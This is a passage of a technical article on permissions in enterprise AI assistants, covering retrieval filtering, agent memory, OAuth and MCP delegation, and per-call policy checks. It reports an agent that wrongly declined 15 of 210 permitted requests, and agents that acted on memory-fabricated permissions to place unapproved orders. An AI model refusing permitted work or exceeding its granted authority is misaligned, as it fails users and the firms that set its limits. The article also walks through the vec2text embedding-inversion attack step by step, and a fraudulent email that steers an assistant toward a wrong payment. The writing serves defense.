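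VEDA ran 8.69 to 42.61 times faster than HoneyBee across three datasets and several storage budgets, and a variant called EffVEDA ran 8.46 to 32.59 times faster. On a million-vector benchmark, EffVEDA planned its partitions in two to four seconds, while VEDA took between 77 seconds and 22 minutes. VEDA's developers reported these figures, and their test queries each used a single role, whereas many employees hold several. The speedups cannot be multiplied by HoneyBee's factor of 6 because the two papers used different workloads and baselines.

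Partitions help most for users who can read little of the collection, such as Ana, who can read 1%. A finance director with access to 80% needs only 12 or 13 candidates to get ten readable results, and Han and colleagues find that one shared index with a filter is more efficient for such broad access. Mixed partitions still need a permission filter, so a poor layout slows searches but cannot by itself leak a document.

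| Design | Where unreadable chunks are stopped | Storage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter after search | Between the store and the prompt | One copy | Misses documents for people who may read little |
| Filter during search | In the store | One copy plus labels | Labels go out of date |
| Row-level security | In the database | One copy | Can be slow when few rows are readable |
| One index per role | Absent from the index searched | 27 times, in Zhong and colleagues' test | Many copies to store and update |
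| Overlapping partitions | In the layout, plus a filter | 1.4 times, in the same paper | Planning, and several copies to update |

### Why one study reports 86% exposure and another none

Liu and colleagues, citing Namboothiri, write that filtering after retrieval exposes unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries. Arceo and Narsing also filtered after retrieval in their tests on larger collections, but found that no unauthorized text was exposed.

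Most of the gap comes from what each study counts. The survey's appendix describes the 86.1% as a rate of unauthorized chunks *retrieved*, which includes chunks that a later filter may remove. Arceo and Narsing count only the chunks that remain after filtering, so a system can score badly on Namboothiri's measure and perfectly on theirs in the same run. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* reports that unrestricted search put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 prompts, while search followed by a filter put them into none.

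In what Namboothiri calls authorization-first retrieval, permissions determine which texts are candidates before any ranking. Namboothiri therefore counts it as a failure as soon as a forbidden chunk enters the candidate list.

Counting does not fully explain the result, because the survey also lists rates of 41.3% and 29.5% for forbidden content in the *answers*, which Namboothiri's method reduced to zero. If a working filter had removed every forbidden chunk before the model read the prompt, the answers should have contained almost none of it. The filter in that baseline probably either missed chunks or ran too late, although the leak detector matched keywords and may have raised some false alarms. Liu and colleagues don't specify where in the pipeline the filter ran. The 86.1% is good evidence of how often relevance alone picks up forbidden text, but only weak evidence against a filter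 that reliably runs before the model reads the prompt.

Retrieving a chunk and then dropping it still carries some risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this design as insufficient on its own, because a single filter failure lets the chunk reach the model. Debugging traces can also leak text. If the retriever logs the text of all 1,000 candidates for Ana's question, about 990 passages that she isn't allowed to read end up in a file that developers can open. Logging document identifiers instead of text avoids this.

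Some systems also add material to the prompt by following links from the vector search results through a graph of related people, companies and documents. If the system checked permissions only on the search results, Ana's assistant could go from an invoice she may read to the employee who approved it, and then to that employee's personnel file. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defense, Retrieval Pivot, that checks permission at every link. According to Liu and colleagues, it cut the measured risk of such leaks from 0.95 to zero across three collections. It remained vulnerable when the researchers corrupted 5–10% of the permission labels at random.

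### Permissions that change after indexing

Labels also become wrong when permissions change after indexing, even if nobody corrupts them. Arceo and Narsing assume that ownership never changes, so their zero-leakage result does not cover this problem.

If Ana moves from accounts to sales, the firm changes her role in its staff directory. A store that labels chunks by role needs no update, provided the server looks up her current roles for each query, whereas one that labels them by user name has to rewrite every chunk she could read. Zhong and colleagues note that role definitions tend to stay stable while people's assignments change often, which favors labeling by role.

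A change to the document's permissions is harder to handle. If the firm starts investigating a supplier and restricts that supplier's contract to the legal team, software must find every chunk of the contract, in every partition that holds a copy, and rewrite the labels. If a nightly job does this, Ana's searches can return the contract until the job runs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls label filtering brittle mainly because policies change often.

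That work's example, an insurer's claims system, combines several designs. It filters by label during the search, checks the results again afterwards, and keeps the restricted class in a separate namespace. If the second check consults live permissions, it catches the contract whose label is out of date. It also takes little work, since it examines perhaps 20 chunks rather than 1,000. But if a manager shares a document with Ana and the label still excludes her, the search never returns it, and the second check can't restore it. With a live check, out-of-date labels can therefore hide some documents from Ana but don't leak any, which is consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. A list of readable documents saved at sign-in would not count as a live check, because it can also go out of date.

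Deleting a document from an HNSW index is difficult because searches use its vectors to reach others. Removing them may make some of the remaining vectors unreachable. Han and colleagues warn that removing a role's vectors from a shared graph can break its connections and force a full rebuild. A store can avoid this with a soft delete, which marks a vector as deleted and hides it from results but leaves it in the graph. Liu and colleagues cite a study, *Ghost Vectors*, in which an attacker who could read soft-deleted embeddings was able to recover some of the original text until the index was rebuilt.

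A deletion therefore happens in two stages: searches stop returning the document, and later its vectors are removed from the index. A firm that has promised to erase a former employee's file needs to use the date of the second stage as the erasure date. Partitioning the index shortens the wait, because the firm has to rebuild only the partitions that held the file, but it needs an accurate record of which ones those were.

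## Embeddings, caches and agent memory as copies that lose their permissions

Only software that checks a document's permissions can enforce them, and an AI system makes many copies of the document's content. The indexer computes embeddings, the assistant writes summaries, and an agent may save facts in long-term memory. Some systems also cache answers and reuse them when someone asks a similar question. None of these copies inherits the document's permissions unless a developer arranges it.

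Suppose the finance director asks why the firm is in dispute with a supplier, and the answer draws on a contract that Ana is not allowed to read. If Ana asks the same question an hour later, the answer cache could return the director's answer. The assistant would not search the vector store, so the store's permission check would not run. Ana would see the answer's text, whereas the key-value cache leaked information through response times.

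In *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems. They found that leaks can start at many points in the pipeline, and that few papers state which leak their work is meant to stop.

### Recovering text from its embedding

An embedding looks like the safest of these copies, since a person can't read a list of 1,536 numbers. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that software often can. Their attack, vec2text, starts from a stolen embedding *e* and looks for the text whose own embedding is closest to it:

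x̂ = argmax over *x* of cos(φ(*x*), *e*)

Here φ is the encoder, the model that turns text into embeddings, and cos is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Nobody can try every possible text, so vec2text improves a guess step by step.

1. **Guess.** A language model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings drafts a text from *e* alone.
2. **Embed.** The attacker runs the draft through the same encoder.
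3. **Compare.** The attacker subtracts the draft's embedding from *e*, which gives the direction and size of the error.
4. **Correct.** A second model takes both embeddings, their difference and the draft, and writes a new draft. The attacker then returns to step 2.

In one example, the hidden text was a sentence about a German glass artist. The first draft had the right name but the wrong birthday and town, with a similarity of 0.85. The third draft lacked only a comma, and the fourth matched the hidden text exactly.

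Vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly after up to 50 rounds of revision, though its first drafts were never exact. Longer texts were much harder to recover. With an OpenAI encoder, exact recovery fell from 60.9% at about 32 tokens to 8.0% at about 81. But an attacker may need only part of a text. In clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, with invented patient names, the attack recovered 89% of full names but only 26% of whole notes.

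Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reproduced the main result and also tried to recover individually embedded passwords. They recovered 36% of easy passwords, such as "mafia4", and 4% of hard ones.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained the attack on newer commercial encoders. They tested 800 texts in each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long, with at most five rounds of correction. Ignoring capitalization, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions, 24.5% of general instructions, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code samples from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

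The health texts were prompts about health topics, not patient records. Many may share stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of", which a language model can guess on its own. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack without the embedding, so their results don't show how much it contributed. They also trained each attack only once and did not measure the recovery of names or numbers. However, their attack kept only one draft at a time. In Morris and colleagues' tests, keeping several drafts raised exact recovery from 40.6% to 92.0%, so an attacker who did the same might recover more.

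The chunks in Ana's store run to a few hundred words, so a thief is unlikely to recover them word for word, but individual facts are easier to recover. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) attacked the embeddings of 98 Wikipedia biographies and recovered 25.5% of people's names and 46.4% of places, but little of the wording. They recovered almost nothing from 100 intensive-care notes written in doctors' shorthand.

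### What an attacker needs

The attacker first needs to get the embeddings. Permission checks in the search don't protect them from someone who can read the store's files, a backup or a hosting company's servers. Chakraborttii and colleagues point out that an insider can copy the index file without triggering the database's API audit log.

The attacker also needs to know how the encoder maps text to numbers. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compared published attacks and found that each needs either access to the encoder or a leaked set of texts paired with their embeddings. Access is easy if the firm uses a commercial encoder, because anyone can pay to use it. In 2023, Morris and colleagues put the price of embedding five million passages at $35. Elaasar and Lopes took about 62 hours on five GPUs to train the attack on text-embedding-3-small. A newer attack,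 ZSInvert, needs no training, because a general-purpose language model proposes texts and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding.

A firm gains little by keeping the name of its encoder secret. Raelijohn and colleagues identified encoders from search results alone, by sending odd queries such as random letters and checking which candidate encoder would return the same documents. Their method requires a copy of the document collection, so it suits public collections better than a firm's private files. But a thief who has the embeddings can count the numbers in each one, which narrows down the possible encoders.

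### What noise and encryption cost

Morris and colleagues tested a simple defense that adds a little random noise to every number in an embedding. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced search quality by about 2% and cut the attack's BLEU score, a measure of overlapping word sequences, to 13% of its original value. However, they had trained the attack on embeddings without noise.

*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that recovers text from noisy embeddings. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to each of an embedding's 768 numbers, the noise has a typical length of 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28, compared with 1 for a normalized embedding. Vec2text subtracts one noisy embedding from another, which raises the noise in the difference to about 0.39, so it corrects for noise instead of meaning. The new attack first runs each embedding through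 a model that estimates the clean version and is trained without any clean examples. This raised BLEU by about 154% over vec2text on noisy embeddings. Vec2text's score was low to begin with, so noise still offers some protection, but less than the original test suggested.

Storing each number in an embedding in 8 bits also removes fine detail. On one collection, Seputis and colleagues found that this cut the BLEU score of the recovered text, which measures its overlap with the original, from 59.1 to 19.0 without changing search quality. On a collection of short questions, the score fell only from 35.9 to 27.3. The researchers used existing attack models, so an attacker who trained a model on 8-bit embeddings might recover more.

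*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaces a document's embedding with embeddings of questions the document could answer, so inverting one yields a question instead of the document. Search quality stayed close to that of an unprotected store. An attacker who knew about the defense still achieved an average word-overlap score of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the questions can reveal some of the document's content, such as the existence of a dispute.

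Disk encryption protects embeddings on a stolen disk but not in a running database, which decrypts them before searching. For the same reason, it doesn't affect search quality. According to *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026), major vendors encrypt disks and network connections but leave embeddings readable in memory and through normal queries. Academic schemes for searching encrypted embeddings lose speed and accuracy, and no major vendor offers one.

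Encryption can also make deletion faster. Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypted the deleted embeddings and discarded the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings and reduced the recovery of personal details to zero. An ordinary database deletion can leave the key on the disk, so the firm has to erase it securely.

None of these defenses makes a readable embedding safe to share freely. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving stored embeddings access controls and retention rules appropriate to the source text.

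### Memory that serves several people

Agent memory usually holds plain text, so reading it doesn't require inverting an embedding. Suppose Ana's manager has an agent that joins the manager's conversations. The manager and a lawyer discuss dropping a supplier while the agent is present. A week later, the supplier asks the agent about the next order. What the lawyer said about dropping the supplier is highly relevant to that question, so a search by relevance alone would put it in the prompt.

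*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* describes a design that labels each memory with its audience, the people present when the agent recorded it. The agent may use a memory only if everyone in the current conversation was in that audience. For example, it can use something it learned in a group with Ana when it later talks to Ana alone, but not after a newcomer joins. If the agent can't identify someone in the conversation, it uses only public memories.

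The study generated 10,000 synthetic histories of conversations among several people. Unrestricted search exposed forbidden items in 82% of prompts, but two implementations that checked permission before ranking exposed none in 200,000. That result follows from the design if the labels and identities are correct. Giving every conversation its own memory also exposed nothing forbidden, but found only 74% of the relevant items that participants were entitled to, compared with 97% for the labeled memory.

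With unrestricted search, most prompts contained forbidden items, but the model gave one person's fact in place of another's in only 7 of 9,984 answers. Testing only the answers could therefore have missed the problem.

The check depends on knowing who is present. In a smaller test with missing, forged or conflicting identity evidence, an agent that carried on as normal exposed forbidden items in 11 of 13 opportunities. Limiting the agent to public memories prevented all 11 exposures but withheld 15 of 43 items people were entitled to see.

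### How a remembered remark becomes a permission

Audience labels control who can see a memory, but the memory can still be wrong. An error is especially risky when the memory records what someone may do. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) gives an example from purchasing. An approver lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, a record in the purchasing system lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. That record describes the supplier and grants nothing, but the model maintaining the agent's memory adds refreshments to the permission. The agent then places a $6,000 order for refreshments that nobody approved.

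An agent's memory can gain false permissions without an attacker. Cerruti and colleagues tested seven models as memory writers on tasks in procurement, cybersecurity and finance. When a writer updated structured records from its previous memory and the latest messages, it created false permissions for up to 45.4% of unauthorized requests. The models that carried out requests acted on a false permission in 99.0% of trials, because they received only the memory and could not detect the error. After the researchers corrected the memory, the unauthorized action occurred in 1 of 390 trials.

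Some writers misread a remark as a new permission. In other cases, an update that withdrew a permission failed a format check, so the old permission stayed in force. The agent's own action log also caused errors. When the researchers fed the log back into memory, writers created 171 permission records that cited only the log, compared with 4 when the researchers fed in neutral notices.

One remedy, source filtering, keeps a permission record only if every source it cites comes from someone entitled to grant that permission. It cut unauthorized actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate actions also fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because the filter deleted valid records that also cited a colleague. False permissions remained for 5.4% of unauthorized requests, because a record can cite the approver's message and still misstate its scope or miss a later withdrawal.

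Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three blocks of messages worked better, cutting unauthorized actions from 27.7% to 4.3% on average across the three areas and slightly raising legitimate ones to 96.0%. However, the writer had to read up to three times as much text, and the benefit could fade quickly. In one procurement test, the unauthorized rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading message but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. All the cases were synthetic, so the rates may differ in a real firm, but an agent's memory is still a poor place to look up whether Ana may make a payment.

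### Who may read a copy made from several sources

A copy built from several sources should be readable only by people who may read all of them. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, the audience of a derived item *d* is the intersection of the audiences of its sources *S*:

Aud(*d*) = ⋂ Aud(*s*), for every *s* in *S*

Suppose the assistant summarizes an invoice, a contract and a personnel note. Ana, her manager and the finance director may read the invoice. Her manager, the director and a lawyer may read the contract, and the director and the head of personnel may read the note. Only the director may read the summary, because no one else may read all three documents.

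An embedding of a single chunk takes that chunk's permissions. The sources of a cached answer are all the texts in the prompt, including those the answer doesn't cite, because the model may have drawn on any of them. The cache has to check that the person asking has permission to read every source before it returns the answer.

The rule can quickly shrink the number of readers. If each source is open to 80% of staff, and access to one is independent of access to another, only about 11% (0.8¹⁰) can read a summary of ten sources. Permissions within a department usually overlap more than that, but one restricted note can still keep nearly everyone from reading a useful summary. The assistant can instead write a separate summary for each audience, but this takes more model calls and creates more copies to maintain.

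A blanket ban on keeping combined copies would be stricter still. In eight matched test cases, entitled readers could access the derived item every time under the intersection rule but never under the ban. During a trial in an existing agent system, however, the agent wrongly declined to answer in 15 of 210 attempts, including all five attempts at a scenario that tested intersection.

The prototypes took about 12 milliseconds to store a derived item with its permissions. Retrieval was slow, with medians of 575 to 815 milliseconds for a store of 134 items on a busy laptop, so those timings are weak evidence of how a production system would perform.

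The rule also requires a complete list of sources for every copy, and the system discards or quarantines any copy whose list has gaps. If someone withdraws a source, the system must find and disable everything built from it. Exceptions don't carry over to copies. If the lawyer lets Ana read one contract, she still can't read an existing summary of it, because the summary could outlast her exception.

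## Whose authority an agent uses when it calls a tool

At hops 5 and 6, the harness calls the accounts system and the payment service, and each checks the credential sent with the call to determine whether to allow it. That credential may belong to Ana, to a service account or to the assistant itself. The choice of credential determines how much damage the assistant could do if someone misled it, and whose name goes into the log.

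### Three ways to give an agent access

The quickest arrangement is to let the assistant sign in as Ana. It can then open everything she can, including her payslips, and pay any supplier she may pay. The log records that Ana paid invoice 4411, whether she or the assistant did it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that people commonly give agents their own credentials. It warns that this leaves gaps in accountability, which matter most in fields such as finance, where a firm may have to prove who approved a transaction.

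With a shared service account, the assistant can reach whatever any employee's task might require. If the personnel department also uses the assistant, the account can open personnel files, and only the harness's code stops the assistant from showing them to Ana. A shared account suits jobs that run overnight with no user present, but Microsoft warns that sharing secrets among several agents erases accountability and slows revocation.

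In the third arrangement, the assistant has its own identity and Ana delegates part of her authority to it.

| Arrangement | What the assistant could reach | What the payment log would say |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's login | Everything Ana can reach | Ana paid invoice 4411 |
| Shared service account | Everything any user's task might need | The assistant's account paid invoice 4411 |
| Own identity, acting for Ana | What Ana, the assistant and the task all allow | The assistant, acting for Ana, paid invoice 4411 |

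Microsoft describes investigations that stall even though the logs are complete, because nobody settled whether the agent was using its own authority, a user's, or a mix of the two. It recommends giving each agent a stable identity with a named owner, and making any extra permissions expire when the task ends.

Surapani and colleagues propose that the identity record also list the agent's tools, since an agent can gain new abilities without any change to its code. If an assistant approved for reading calendars later receives a payment tool, the old approval no longer covers everything it can do. They recommend a new approval whenever someone adds a tool or changes a tool's description. They also suggest suspending or retiring an identity instead of deleting it, so that old log entries still refer to an existing record.

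### Permission as an overlap

Under delegation, the assistant's effective permission *E* is the intersection of what the user may do (*U*), what the firm lets the agent do (*A*) and what the task needs (*T*):

*E* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

Systems usually express these permissions as scopes, short names for kinds of access. For Ana's request, they might look like this.

| Scope | Ana | Assistant | Task | Result |
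|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoices:read | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| emails:read | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| payments:create | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| emails:send | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| payroll:read | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| suppliers:edit | Yes | No | No | Refused |

If the assistant hands work to a sub-agent, the same rule applies again, starting from the permissions the assistant has left:

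*E*ₙ₊₁ = *E*ₙ ∩ *A*ₙ₊₁ ∩ *T*ₙ₊₁

Each delegation can only keep or narrow the permissions, because an intersection contains only what all its inputs share. Suppose the assistant asks a search sub-agent to find out why the invoice is unpaid and gives it only invoices:read and emails:read. It gives a payment sub-agent only payments:create. If the search sub-agent reads the fraudulent email and tries to make a payment, the payment service refuses because that sub-agent lacks payments:create, even though Ana and the assistant both have it.

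The rule would also stop the payment in Surapani and colleagues' invoice-summary example, because that task never included the payments:create scope. It would not stop the fraud against Ana, because payments:create also covers a payment to the wrong account. Stopping that fraud requires a rule that restricts the call's arguments.

Somebody also has to decide which scopes the task needs. If the model decides after reading the supplier's email, the fraudster can influence the decision, so the harness should set the scopes from Ana's words before any retrieved text arrives. Surapani and colleagues point out that a request such as "triage these tickets" expresses a goal but sets no limits that software can check. The harness therefore has to guess, and it may choose scopes so narrow that they interrupt the work or so broad that they give little protection.

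Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that may read contracts and send email can send contracts to anyone. The overlap rule would allow both permissions because it checks each scope separately. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such combinations as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

The overlap can also be too strict. Before paying, the assistant may need to compare an account number with a file of verified bank details that Ana is not allowed to open. Giving the assistant wider access than Ana's would put it in the same position as Hardy's compiler, with two sources of authority. It is safer for the payment service to compare the details under its own authority and return only "match" or "no match".

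### How the assistant gets a token under MCP

MCP bases its authorization on OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorize one program to use another service without sharing their password with it. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the current revision on July 28, 2026. In MCP's terms, the harness is a client, the payment tool runs on an MCP server, and a separate authorization server signs Ana in and issues tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* describes the exchange between these three.

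1. **Refusal.** The harness calls the payment server without a token. The server replies with the status code 401 and the address of a metadata file. It should also name the scope the call needs, here payments:create.
2. **Discovery.** The file tells the harness which authorization server to use. The harness reads that server's own metadata and records its exact identifier.
3. **Preparation.** The harness generates a random secret and computes a fingerprint of it. Nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the secret.
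4. **Consent.** The harness opens Ana's browser at the authorization server and sends along its client ID, the scope, the fingerprint and the address of the payment server. Ana signs in and approves.
5. **Code.** The authorization server returns a one-time code through the browser, preferably with its own identifier. The harness compares this with the identifier it recorded. The comparison defeats an attacker who runs a different authorization server and wants the harness to send the code there.
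6. **Exchange.** The harness sends the code and the original secret to the authorization server and receives an access token. A thief who intercepted only the code can't complete this step.
7. **Acceptance.** The harness repeats its call with the token attached. The payment server checks that the token is valid, covers the scope and names this server as its intended recipient.

The harness sends the payment server's address in a field called the resource parameter in step 4 and again in step 6. The authorization server uses this field to identify the service the token is for, and the token records that service as its audience. Suppose the assistant also uses a currency converter run by someone dishonest. The operator receives a token with every call, but the payment server will reject that token because its audience is the converter. This protection depends on the receiving server checking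 the audience, which a firm can test by sending the payment server a token issued for another service and confirming that the call fails.

If the payment server needs to call a bank, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it from forwarding the token it received from the harness. The server must get a separate token from the bank's authorization server. Otherwise the bank would have to accept tokens issued for the payment server, which would defeat the audience check.

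But the ban leaves a gap in the records. If the payment server uses one bank credential for all its customers, the bank can't tell that a transfer was for Ana. Only the payment server can link the transfer to her, so it has to enforce her limits and log that link.

When a token lacks a scope for a later call, the server should return a 403 error and name the missing scope. The harness then requests a new token covering both its earlier scopes and the new one. Including the earlier scopes preserves permissions that other operations still need, but by the end of a long session, the assistant may hold a token with every scope it has needed. A firm can limit this by requesting payments:create in a separate token that expires within minutes.

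Each addition may also bring Ana another consent screen. NIST's post warns that people who see too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading. It also warns about elicitation, an MCP feature that lets a tool request information from the user during a call. If Ana gives a tool her password that way, the assistant is back to using her login.

### What MCP requires and what it leaves open

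The Model Context Protocol specification makes authorization optional, so a server that lets anyone in can still conform. The other entries in this table apply to implementations that support authorization.

| Matter | Status |
|---|---|
| Supporting authorization at all | Optional |
| Using MCP's flow for connections over HTTP | Recommended |
| Server publishes which authorization server to use | Mandatory |
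| Client uses the secret and fingerprint from step 3 | Mandatory |
| Client sends the resource parameter | Mandatory |
| Server checks that it is the token's audience | Mandatory |
| Server forwards the client's token to another service | Forbidden |
| Client checks the authorization server's identifier, if present | Mandatory |
| Authorization server includes its identifier | Recommended, expected to become mandatory |
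| Authorization server issues short-lived access tokens | Recommended |

Two rows allow weaker security. An authorization server may omit its identifier, and if its metadata doesn't indicate that it sends one, the client proceeds without the check in step 5. Limits on token lifetimes are also only recommended, so a conforming system can issue tokens that last for months.

Tools that run on Ana's own computer and communicate with the harness through standard input and output should not use this flow. They take credentials from their environment instead, and these are often long-lived keys like the ones GitGuardian found in MCP configuration files.

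The July revision also dropped sessions, so each request must now contain everything the server needs to interpret it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) recommends that clients include their name in each request. The client supplies that name itself, so logs should record it only as a label and take the caller's identity from the token. A server that needs to keep information between calls now issues a handle, a reference that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The server should check that the handle belongs to the person named in the token, because text the model has read could lead it to supply another person's handle.

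### How a client introduces itself

Before step 4, the authorization server must identify the program making the request. Under dynamic client registration, the program sends its name and return address, and the server creates an ID for it. MCP's maintainers have deprecated this method, though it still works and will remain for at least twelve months. They point out on the Model Context Protocol blog that nobody can register every client with every authorization server.

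The replacement is a client ID metadata document, which gives the client's name and the return addresses it may use. The document's web address serves as the client's ID. The authorization server fetches the document, checks that the ID inside matches the address exactly, and refuses to send a code to a return address that isn't listed. Trust therefore depends on control of a web domain, and the same ID works with any authorization server that supports the method. If the firm has registered an ID for the client in advance, the client should still prefer that one.

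The document doesn't protect programs that receive the code on the user's own machine. A malicious program on Ana's laptop could present the assistant's public web address as its ID and collect the code locally. MCP requires the authorization server to show the host name of the return address clearly and recommends an extra warning for local addresses, but these measures only help if Ana notices them.

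### A thief inherits standing access

Long-lived delegation caused one of the largest thefts of business data in 2025. Drift, a chat agent owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, answers visitors on its customers' websites. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales records and support cases, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for those connections.

Google's threat analysts reported that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export data from many Salesforce accounts between August 8 and at least August 18, 2025. The attacker searched the exported records for passwords and cloud access keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20. Google estimated that more than 700 organizations were potentially affected. One of them, Cloudflare, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, because customers had included secrets in support cases.

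The thief used genuine tokens for connections the customers had approved, so the thief didn't have to break into Salesforce or fool the chat agent. The tokens gave access even when no visitor was chatting, which let the thief read everything Drift was allowed to read. In terms of the overlap rule, the agent had a permission set and the task imposed no limit. Okta, an identity company, reported that an attempt against its own Salesforce account failed because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses.

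Shorter-lived access tokens would have helped only if the thief could not renew them. OAuth clients often hold a refresh token, and anyone who steals it may be able to keep obtaining new access tokens. For clients that can't keep a secret, such as desktop programs, MCP requires authorization servers to replace a refresh token each time it is used. NIST's post recommends tying tokens to a cryptographic key so that a copied token is useless without the key, but an intruder who controls the machine holding both can still use them. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

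Surapani and colleagues suggest separating the credential that proves which program is running from the authority to act. A chat agent would hold only the credential and would request authority for each action, specifying the user and task. Someone who stole the credential would still need each request to pass a policy check.

### When agents call other agents

If the assistant passes the payment to a sub-agent that runs as a separate service, the sub-agent needs its own credential, and its request to the payment service must show that the payment is for Ana. Engineers usually combine two mechanisms to meet these requirements.

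Workload identity, the platform-signed token that can replace keys for model endpoints, identifies the program but not the person it is serving. The sub-agent may serve Ana and the finance director from the same running program, and its workload identity would be the same for both.

Token exchange lets the sub-agent get a token that also identifies the person it is acting for. The sub-agent sends the authorization server the token it received, along with proof of its own identity, and asks for a new token for the payment service. The new token can name Ana as the subject and the sub-agent as the actor, with the assistant listed as the earlier actor. The server can also give the new token a narrower scope.

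The combination works for one or two hops, but several things go wrong in longer chains.

- **Earlier agents don't count.** The OAuth token exchange standard, RFC 8693, treats earlier actors in the list as information only. A service is not supposed to use them in access decisions, so it can't refuse a payment because an untrusted agent took part two hops earlier.
- **Narrowing is a policy choice.** An authorization server can issue a new token with scopes as broad as its policy allows. It has to compare the request with the original token to enforce the overlap rule.
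- **The purpose disappears.** The assistant may give the sub-agent a shortened description of the task. Surapani and colleagues describe the resulting action as authenticated but "semantically detached from the original authorization".
- **Companies don't share a policy.** A supplier's agent may trust the firm's platform without knowing who Ana is, and may not learn promptly that the firm has withdrawn her permission.

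Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, addresses part of the third problem by replacing a bare scope with structured details. A token could then allow one payment for invoice 4411 up to a stated amount. Transaction Tokens, which are still a draft specification, are designed to carry such details through the whole call chain.

Another approach lets each agent narrow a token without contacting the authorization server. Macaroons, a type of token that Surapani and colleagues consider suitable for sub-agents, start with a keyed fingerprint of an identifier. Each holder can add a restriction and compute a new fingerprint, using the previous one as the key:

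*f*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)
*f*ᵢ = HMAC(*f*ᵢ₋₁, restrictionᵢ)

HMAC computes the fingerprint, and only the server that checks the token knows the secret key *K*. The assistant could add "invoice 4411 only" and pass on just the new fingerprint. The sub-agent can't recover the old fingerprint, so it can add further restrictions but not remove the assistant's. The server recomputes the chain from *K* and refuses the request if the fingerprints differ or the call breaks a restriction.

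This enforces the narrowing of authority mathematically rather than by policy, but the server must still be able to evaluate every restriction. A payment service can check an invoice number, for example, but would struggle to apply a condition such as "only if the supplier's complaint is justified".

### NIST's agent identity project

Standards bodies have not yet settled how to combine these pieces. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project to show how existing standards could work for agents. The project would cover identifying agents, authorizing them, delegating a person's authority, logging actions and tracking where data came from. The candidate standards include OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, a framework for workload identity.

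The concept paper was open for comment until April 2. Its unresolved questions included how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment, and how to determine whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources.

The proposal covers only agents inside organizations. It excludes retrieval-augmented generation and, initially, external agents from untrusted sources. A firm like Ana's could expect help with payments and delegation, but not with permissions in its vector store. The planned result is a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products.

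*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has since published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. In an August post, NIST criticized shared credentials, long-lived tokens and broad permissions. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October.

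NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". It still lists the project as soliciting comments on a rolling basis, with a draft project description to come. The listing for Galluzzo's conference session on November 10, 2026, likewise called the project "planned".

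## Checking each tool call against a policy

The token at hop 6 lets the assistant create payments for Ana, but doesn't limit the amount or the account. To stop a payment to the fraudster, software has to read the contents of each call and compare them with a policy before the money leaves.

Surapani and colleagues describe some practices that are weaker than checking each call. A firm may approve a tool once, before the work begins, hide the tools an agent doesn't need but leave the others unrestricted, or rely on reading the log afterwards. None of these would catch a wrong account number before the call runs.

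### From a proposed payment to a decision

1. **Intercept.** The model proposes a payment, and the harness sends the proposal to an enforcement point. The payment service has to refuse calls that arrive by any other route.
2. **Freeze the request.** The enforcement point reads the tool's name and arguments and fixes them. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a paper from the network company Cloudflare, advises executing exactly the request that passed the check. Otherwise the account number could change in between.
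3. **Look up the facts.** Ana's identity comes from the token, the amount due from the accounts system and the account number from the supplier register. None of these facts comes from the model, which has read the fraudulent email.
4. **Evaluate the rules.** The enforcement point compares the request and the facts with each rule that covers the tool.
5. **Decide.** It allows the call, refuses it or asks a person. After a refusal, it gives the model the reason, so the assistant can carry on with the rest of the task.

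If invoice 4411 is for 900, the policy for Ana's request could look like this.

```
allow   read_invoice    if invoice = 4411
allow   search_emails   if supplier = supplier on invoice 4411
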